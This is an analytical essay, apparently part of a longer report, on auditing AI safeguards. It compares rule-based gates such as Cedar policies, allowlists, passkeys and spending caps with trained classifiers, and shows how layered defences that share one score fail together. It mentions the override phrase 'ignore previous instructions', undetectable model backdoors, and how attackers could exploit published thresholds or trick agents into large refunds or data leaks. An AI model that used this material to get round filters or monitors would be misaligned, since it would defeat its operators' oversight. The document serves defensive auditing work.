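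Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depended on a finding of fact. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank almost always refused the loan if the score was too low. An auditor could collect the same kind of evidence about an AI safeguard by holding the score constant and by showing reviewers altered scores. If reviewers nearly always follow the score, their presence alone doesn't show that a person made the decision.

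The law applies only to decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The court found that a score that usually determines whether someone gets a loan meets this condition. It didn't consider access to AI models, and the effect of losing a chatbot account may range from minor to the loss of a livelihood, depending on the customer.

### AI bills of materials

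A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a program. If someone discovers a security flaw in one component, companies can use the inventory to find which of their products contain it. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of the minimum information such an inventory should include for an AI system.

For the invented gate, the inventory would name both of the company's classifiers, with their versions and producers. It would also include a hash of each model, so an auditor could tell whether the company had replaced a model between two replays. It would describe the training data, how people labelled it, and how data flows to outside services. The G7 group's examples of security controls include "input/output filters" and anomaly detection.

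The inventory would not have to include the 0.80 threshold, the origin of the blocklist's entries or anything about the reviewers' decisions. The company could list the blocklist as a database, but that wouldn't show who added an address. These omissions make sense for an inventory meant to track security flaws, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group expects others to extend its list.

Two common file formats for these inventories can still leave out the threshold the company's gate uses. SPDX's *metricDecisionThreshold* describes a field for the threshold behind a reported performance figure, such as a classifier's precision at a threshold of 0.5. The company could fill it in correctly while its gate used 0.80. CycloneDX's *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* reserves categories for properties of models, tokenizers (which split text into pieces) and prompts, but none for thresholds or reviewers.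 To record these, a company would have to add its own fields or keep a separate document like the dependency table.

### What to publish and what to show only to auditors

AI developers already publish parts of such a table, including Microsoft's default filter threshold, Anthropic's list of accepted identity documents and OpenAI's accuracy figures for its moderation model. They leave out many other thresholds and formulas and publish little about who can change a setting or how often it changes.

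Businesses that build on these companies' models can run some of the tests themselves, for example by rescoring stored messages after an upgrade, but a person whose account a company has closed can't.

Developers can object that publishing a threshold would help people stay just below it. How much it helps depends on the safeguard. Keeping a rate limit secret does little, because anyone can find it by sending requests until the service refuses one. Secrecy protects a usage alarm better, since a customer may not learn she triggered it until weeks later, if at all. If a cutoff of 500 requests were published, a reseller would know exactly how to divide the traffic among accounts. A score threshold of 0.80 is less useful to an attacker who can't see the scores. Attackers who read a published blocklist of phrases would know which spellings to avoid.

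Confidential access avoids much of this problem. CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports that examiners have begun asking banks to map how they use AI in areas such as customer identity checks and sanctions screening. Its three sources spoke anonymously because the discussions are private. That privacy lets examiners ask detailed questions without revealing to money launderers what the banks look for.

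Outsiders then have to trust the auditor, and a rejected applicant may be no better off than the woman who asked SCHUFA about her score. A company could reduce both problems by publishing the test results without the settings. Results such as "an update changed 260 of 10,000 decisions" or "we can't trace 10% of our blocklist" show customers how stable and well documented the gate is, and are of little use to an abuser. Other results are more sensitive. If a test showed that the identity check accepted most forgeries of one country's passport, the company should tell the auditor at once and the public only after fixing the flaw.

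## Whether the inspectability advantage survives

Amazon, Google and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) all recommend putting fixed rules around AI models, and for similar reasons. Their reasoning fits into a short argument, though none of them sets it out in exactly this form:

1. People can read a rule-based layer in full.
2. If people can read something in full, they can check it before anyone relies on it.
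3. Nobody can check a trained model's dispositions, meaning how it would respond to every input it might receive, in the same way.
4. Rule-based layers therefore give an assurance that trained models cannot.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C sets out the NCSC's view that designers should rely more on "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards" that limit what a system can do, because language models don't separate instructions from data. Díaz and colleagues write that defences based on models "cannot provide absolute guarantees".

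### Reading the whole layer

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has some of the best examples of readable rules. Its *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* presents Cedar, a language for rules about which actions an AI agent may take. One sample rule allows bulk discounts for platinum customers who order at least 50 items, except on limited-edition or seasonal products. AWS says that auditors without a technical background can understand this rule, and that seems right.

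To predict a decision, an auditor also needs to know where the facts come from. AWS points out that the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model can't manipulate, while the quantity and product types come from the model's request. If the discount software doesn't compare those values with the actual order, a model that reports 50 items for an order of five will get the discount.

Some Cedar rules now depend on trained models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced in June that the rules can use results from Guardrails, the company's content-detection service. In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, the developer Jinno (2026) tested a rule that blocks a request if its violence score is above 0.2, the default threshold. In one set-up, Jinno sent the same violent Japanese sentence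 four times, and the rule blocked it three times. Jinno suspects that the score varied around the threshold.

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* promises "deterministic enforcement". The comparison with 0.2 is deterministic, but the person who sent the sentence got two different answers, which nobody could have predicted from the rule.

Premise 1 is therefore true of the text of most rules but often false of the layer as a whole. It holds for the whole layer when there are few rules and their inputs are facts the service records itself, such as a refund amount. It fails when a rule relies on Stripe's "highest" risk level, a country that a vendor estimated from an IP address, or a blocklist that a classifier fills every night.

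### What a check before use can prove

When a rule's inputs are plain facts, people can check it very thoroughly. AWS has a tool that turns Cedar rules into mathematical formulas to check how the rules would handle every possible request. It can find, for example, that a refund rule will never apply because it requires the customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum".

The tool also compares versions of the rules. In one example, an administrator narrows the discount rule's exception for limited-edition products to orders of more than 200 items. The extra condition makes the rule look stricter, but a customer who orders 73 limited-edition items can now get the discount, and the tool reports that the new version is more permissive. A test order might have revealed this too, but the tool also proves that the refund rule in the same set still allows exactly the same requests as before, which no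 number of test orders could do.

These proofs show whether rules are consistent, not whether they suit their purpose. AWS lets administrators describe a rule in plain English and has a language model translate it into Cedar. One example in the AWS documentation lets a refund agent process refunds below $500. If the model wrote $5,000 by mistake, the rule would still allow some refunds and refuse others, so it should pass the checks AWS describes. A person who compared the rule with the English description would notice the error, and AWS tells developers to make this comparison. But if the administrator had chosen a bad number herself, there would be no earlier text to compare it with.

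*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a fully readable set of 174 regular expressions that check an AI agent's proposed actions. The rules missed 6.1% of harmful actions in a collection that the developers had already used to find and add missing rules. In another collection, about cloud accounts, databases and similar systems, they missed 46 of 87 harmful actions, or 52.9%.

The developers hadn't written rules for that second area. A careful reader could have noticed that rules about cloud accounts were missing, which is an advantage over a trained model. But she couldn't have estimated the 52.9% without a set of harmful actions to test, and she would need the same set to test a classifier.

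A rule can also fail in ways its text doesn't suggest. Jinno wrote one rule to cover two AI services, and AWS accepted and activated it. The gate then blocked every request to one of the services, including harmless ones, because it couldn't find data it needed to evaluate the rule. Two separate rules with the same content worked. This gate at least refused requests it couldn't evaluate, whereas Microsoft's content filter lets requests through when it is down.

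### What nobody can check in a trained model

The most striking evidence for premise 3 is mathematical. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, for certain kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find, even if the tester has a complete description of the model. A backdoor is a secret way of altering an input so that the model gives the answer the attacker wants. The attacker can use the prescribed training method and data, and needs to control only the random numbers used in training.

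The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and doesn't show that anyone has done this to a commercial classifier. But it means that access to every number in a model can't always rule out a hidden disposition.

Premise 3 is too broad if "trained model" means anything an algorithm fitted to data. An algorithm produced the three-rule list that predicts arrests, and people can check it just as they would a hand-written one. The same is true of a single fitted threshold.

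Testing also gives some assurance about large models. Suppose a classifier flags none of 3,000 randomly chosen harmless requests. If its false-positive rate were 0.1%, the chance of no flags would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. The company can be 95% confident that the rate on similar requests is below 0.1%. It can't draw the same kind of conclusion about harmful requests, because attackers don't choose their wording at random.

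Word filters are vulnerable to attackers in much the same way. David C warns against blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack. Yang notes that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. Although anyone can work out what such a filter will do with a given message, nobody can list all the messages that attackers will think of. Rules have a clearer advantage when they restrict an action. If the payment system enforces a $500 limit on refunds, an attacker can't get a $600 refund by rewording the request.

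### Two gates that always agree

A thought experiment separates the value of human authorship from the value of readable text. A company has two gates for new accounts. An engineer wrote one, which refuses a purchase if the account is less than seven days old and has at least three failed payments. An algorithm fitted the other to past fraud cases. Both gates make the same decision in every case. What does an inspector know about the hand-written gate that she doesn't know about the fitted one?

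If the algorithm produced a rule with the same wording as the engineer's, she knows exactly as much about the decisions each rule produces, and only their histories differ. The engineer may be able to explain that thieves used to abandon stolen cards within a week, which suggests when the rule will become outdated and what exceptions it needs. For the fitted gate, she can ask for the data and check how many more mistakes a cutoff of six or eight days would have caused. An engineer who chose seven days just because it is a week can't give her a useful reason or a measurement, so human authorship helps only if the author had reasons and someone recorded them.

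Suppose the fitted gate is a neural network. If accounts can be up to 3,650 days old and have up to 100 failed payments, there are 3,651 × 101 = 368,751 possible cases. A computer can quickly compare the network with the written rule on all of them. If the two always agree, the inspector can use the rule to predict the network perfectly, even though nobody understands the network's weights.

This doesn't work if the gates judge text. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible strings of 20 words. The inspector could test a million messages, find that the gates agree on all of them and still miss a secret trigger in the network. The thought experiment assumes that the gates always agree, but in practice she couldn't verify this. With the written filter, she could search the filter's text for any condition that might act as a trigger. She could do this because the filter is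 in a form she can read, even if an algorithm wrote it.

The gates may also stop agreeing when the company changes them. If the engineer raises the age cutoff from seven days to ten, this affects only accounts seven to nine days old with at least three failed payments. If the company retrains the network to get the same change, other decisions may change too, so the inspector has to compare the gates again.

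### How far a rule can contain its learned parts

Defenders of rule-based layers can accept this and reply that the learned parts of a gate usually do one narrow job, such as scoring violence, so they are easier to test than a whole chatbot. But a component with a narrow job may still be a very large model, as Anthropic's Claude-based classifiers are.

Other learned parts are small and can be easier to check than a large set of hand-written rules. An inspector can recheck the fitted limit on failed logins by trying all 99 possible values. Yang's 174 rules form 15,051 pairs that might conflict, far too many for a person to keep in mind. An inspector who only counted learned parts would still rank the login limit as riskier than Yang's rules.

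A rule can limit how much damage a learned part can do. Consider a rule that blocks a purchase if it costs more than $500 or if its fraud score is at least 0.8. The score can only add blocks, so no mistake in the model can let a $501 purchase through. If the rule used "and" instead of "or", a low score would let a purchase of any size through. An inspector can see this difference without knowing anything about the model.

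The limit in this example works in only one direction, so a faulty score could still block every purchase, much as the zero scores in Cloudflare's outage blocked ordinary visitors. The company could prevent that by always allowing purchases below $20, always blocking those above $500 and using the score only in between. If 70% of purchases were below $20 and 2% were above $500, the score could affect at most the remaining 28%. The company would still have to test how accurate the score is for those purchases.

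Companies have to design such limits deliberately. In Jinno's demonstration, one rule permitted everything and another blocked whatever scored above 0.2, so the classifier alone determined whether the gate stopped a violent message.

Developers can also log decisions and replay them. AWS records every decision its policy engine makes, and the error message Jinno received named the responsible rule. Like Stripe, AWS lets developers run a rule in a mode that logs its decisions without enforcing them. If the log includes the score, an auditor can repeat the comparison with the threshold exactly, but she also needs the same model to repeat the scoring.

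Yang found that the model can easily change unnoticed. The study also had language models judge the agent actions, and in 50 of 112 batches for one of these models, the provider's service used a different version from the one requested. In 36 of these batches, the only evidence was a field that recorded the model's version on every call. Versions can differ greatly. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of 560 harmful actions and raised false alarms on 4 of 379 harmless ones. In a later run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21 harmful actions but raised 76 false alarms. An auditor whose log recorded only "Claude Sonnet" couldn't tell which version had made a decision. Even with a complete log, an auditor who replays past requests after an update won't learn how the gate will treat new kinds of request.

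The last reply is that enforcement claims survive even when adequacy claims don't. This is correct, as the rate limit of 500 requests a week shows, but an enforcement claim is much more useful when the rule limits the harm itself or a step that the harm requires. "No refund exceeds $500" directly limits a loss. "No request with a violence score above 0.2 gets through" may be just as true, but a reader can't tell from it how much violent content gets through. "A reviewer sees every flagged case" doesn't determine what the reviewer will decide.

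### Controls with few or no learned parts

Some safeguards meet this condition without using a trained model when they make a decision.

| Control | What it guarantees if it works as designed | Harm it leaves untouched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware passkey | Nobody can sign in without a registered device | Misuse by the account's owner |
| Cryptographic signature | A message came from someone with the key, and nobody has altered it since | Harmful messages from someone with the key |
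| Network isolation | The system can't send data over a network | Damage inside the system, and false answers |
| Fixed allowlist | An agent can use only the listed sites or tools | Misuse of a listed site or tool |
| Hard spending cap | Total spending through one channel stays below a set amount | Smaller losses, and harms that cost no money |

Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members of its cyber programme to use hardware-backed passkeys, according to Yubico (2026), which sells such keys. Members who don't comply keep only standard access to OpenAI's models, Biometric Update reports. A passkey is a pair of linked cryptographic keys, one private and one public. The private key stays on the member's device. When the member signs in, OpenAI sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and OpenAI checks the signature with the public key. The passkey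 works only for the website where the member registered it, so a fake login page can't collect anything useful. The sign-in process doesn't involve a score or a fitted threshold.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI requires stronger authentication for users of its most powerful AI models* (2026) quotes a Yubico executive who contrasts "probabilistic" security with "cryptographic certainty". "Cryptographic certainty" fairly describes the signature but not the whole account. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* warns that if members don't need the key for every request, a thief could take over a session that is already open.

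OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes shorter sessions, which reduce this risk. The setting also turns off account recovery by email and text message, so a thief who takes over someone's phone number can't use it to get in, but OpenAI's support staff can't help a member who has lost every key. Organisations may instead attest that their own login system resists phishing, and OpenAI relies on that statement for their members.

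A passkey also can't correct mistakes made before the member received access. OpenAI first relies on Persona's scores and its own judgment of the applicant. If the face comparison accepts an impostor, the passkey will protect the impostor's account just as it would a legitimate member's.

Signatures on an agent's actions have a similar limit. Saboo and Dong describe a refund agent that signs its requests with a key stored in tamper-resistant hardware. The signature no longer matches if someone changes an $80 refund to $8,000 after the agent has signed it, but it is valid if an attacker persuades the agent to request $8,000.

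Network isolation and restricted permissions work even if nobody recognises an attack. David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model that reads email from strangers then has no access to privileged tools, whether or not an email contains hidden instructions. If the model also has no network connection, it can't send private data to an attacker. It could still write a false summary of the email, and someone might act on it.

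Unlike a blocklist, an allowlist forbids anything it doesn't list. AWS blocks every tool until a rule permits it, and it hides tools that would always be refused from the model. If an agent may visit only eight websites, an inspector can read the eight entries and know that the agent can't reach any other site, including sites that don't exist yet. The list doesn't control what the agent does on those eight sites, so a tricked agent could publish private data on one that allows comments. Allowlists also work best when they are short, because a company would probably need a classifier to choose a million "safe" sites.

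A spending cap's protection depends on whether it limits each payment or the total. AWS's sample rule allows refunds below $500, so an agent could issue 20 refunds of $499, worth $9,980, without breaking it. Cedar evaluates one request at a time and can't describe a sequence of actions (InfoQ, 2026). Dogwood, a newer language, can add conditions across actions, such as staying under a running total. If that total is $2,000 a day, even an attacker who completely controls the agent can't take more than that in daily refunds. A manager may have picked the number by experience, but she can understand what it means in dollars, while she has no similar way to understand a violence threshold of 0.2.

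None of these controls prevents a model from giving a dangerous answer to a verified customer who asks for it, because the customer is allowed to use the channel that carries the answer. To stop such answers, a developer has to judge their content, which usually requires a trained model or a person.

### When several layers share one score

Developers rarely rely on one safeguard, and they expect each layer to catch some of what the others miss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* remarks that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". If three layers miss harmful cases at rates m₁, m₂ and m₃, and their failures are independent, then

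**share missed by all three = m₁ × m₂ × m₃.**

Three layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests would together miss 0.1% if their misses were independent. If all three depend on the same score and miss the same requests, they together still miss 10%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same calculation for ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they are independent, but one in ten if they always fail together.

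A system might have a word filter that uses a list compiled by a classifier, an alarm that counts the classifier's flags, and a team that reviews the flagged accounts. All three depend on the same classifier, even though they appear as separate safeguards on a diagram. If the classifier gives a new kind of harmful request a low score, the request's wording never gets onto the list, the alarm doesn't count it, and no reviewer sees it.

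Even a partly shared weakness removes most of the benefit. Suppose 5% of harmful requests are in a language that the classifier handles badly, and all three layers miss them. On the other 95%, each layer independently misses about 5.3%, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. Together, the layers miss

**0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.0%.**

That is 50 times the rate for independent layers. Yang proposes a way to express such results as a number of independent layers:

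**number of layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(average miss rate),**

where the average is the geometric mean of the individual rates. Three independent layers count as 3, and three that always fail together count as 1 if their miss rates are equal. The three in the example with the shared language problem count as about 1.3.

Yang's own data show a similar effect. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of 560 harmful actions. Both judges missed 5.2% of the actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, so the pair counts as about 1.3 independent layers. The 174 rules alone missed 13.4%. The rules and one of the judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent, so this pair counts as about 2.1 layers.

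Judges from different companies brought no clear improvement over judges from the same company. Some actions may be hard for any language model to judge. Yang estimates that this difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the method. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a related finding by Nogueira and colleagues that a majority vote among programs written by five AI models gave less than half the reliability gain that independent errors would have allowed.

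Rules can be valuable even if nobody reads them, because they make different mistakes from models. Yang added either the rules or a fourth judge to four groups of three judges, and counted a referral to a human as a miss. Across the four groups, the rules caught 86 harmful actions that the judges had let through, while the fourth judge caught 22. A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by 20% but caught nothing that the groups of judges had let through.

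Yang acknowledges that the tests included no attacker who adapted to the safeguards, and that finding no clear link between the errors of rules and judges doesn't show that the errors are independent. Making different mistakes is also not enough if a layer makes too many of them. The rule layer missed 53% of harmful actions in the cloud collection, and at that rate it would let through about half of what its partner misses.

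The rules in that study used no output from a model. If a developer added a classifier's score to them, or let the classifier fill one of their lists, the rules could acquire the classifier's blind spots and remain just as easy to read. An inspector who examined each layer separately could approve all of them without noticing the shared blind spots. She would find them only by recording the links between layers, as in the dependency table for the invented gate.
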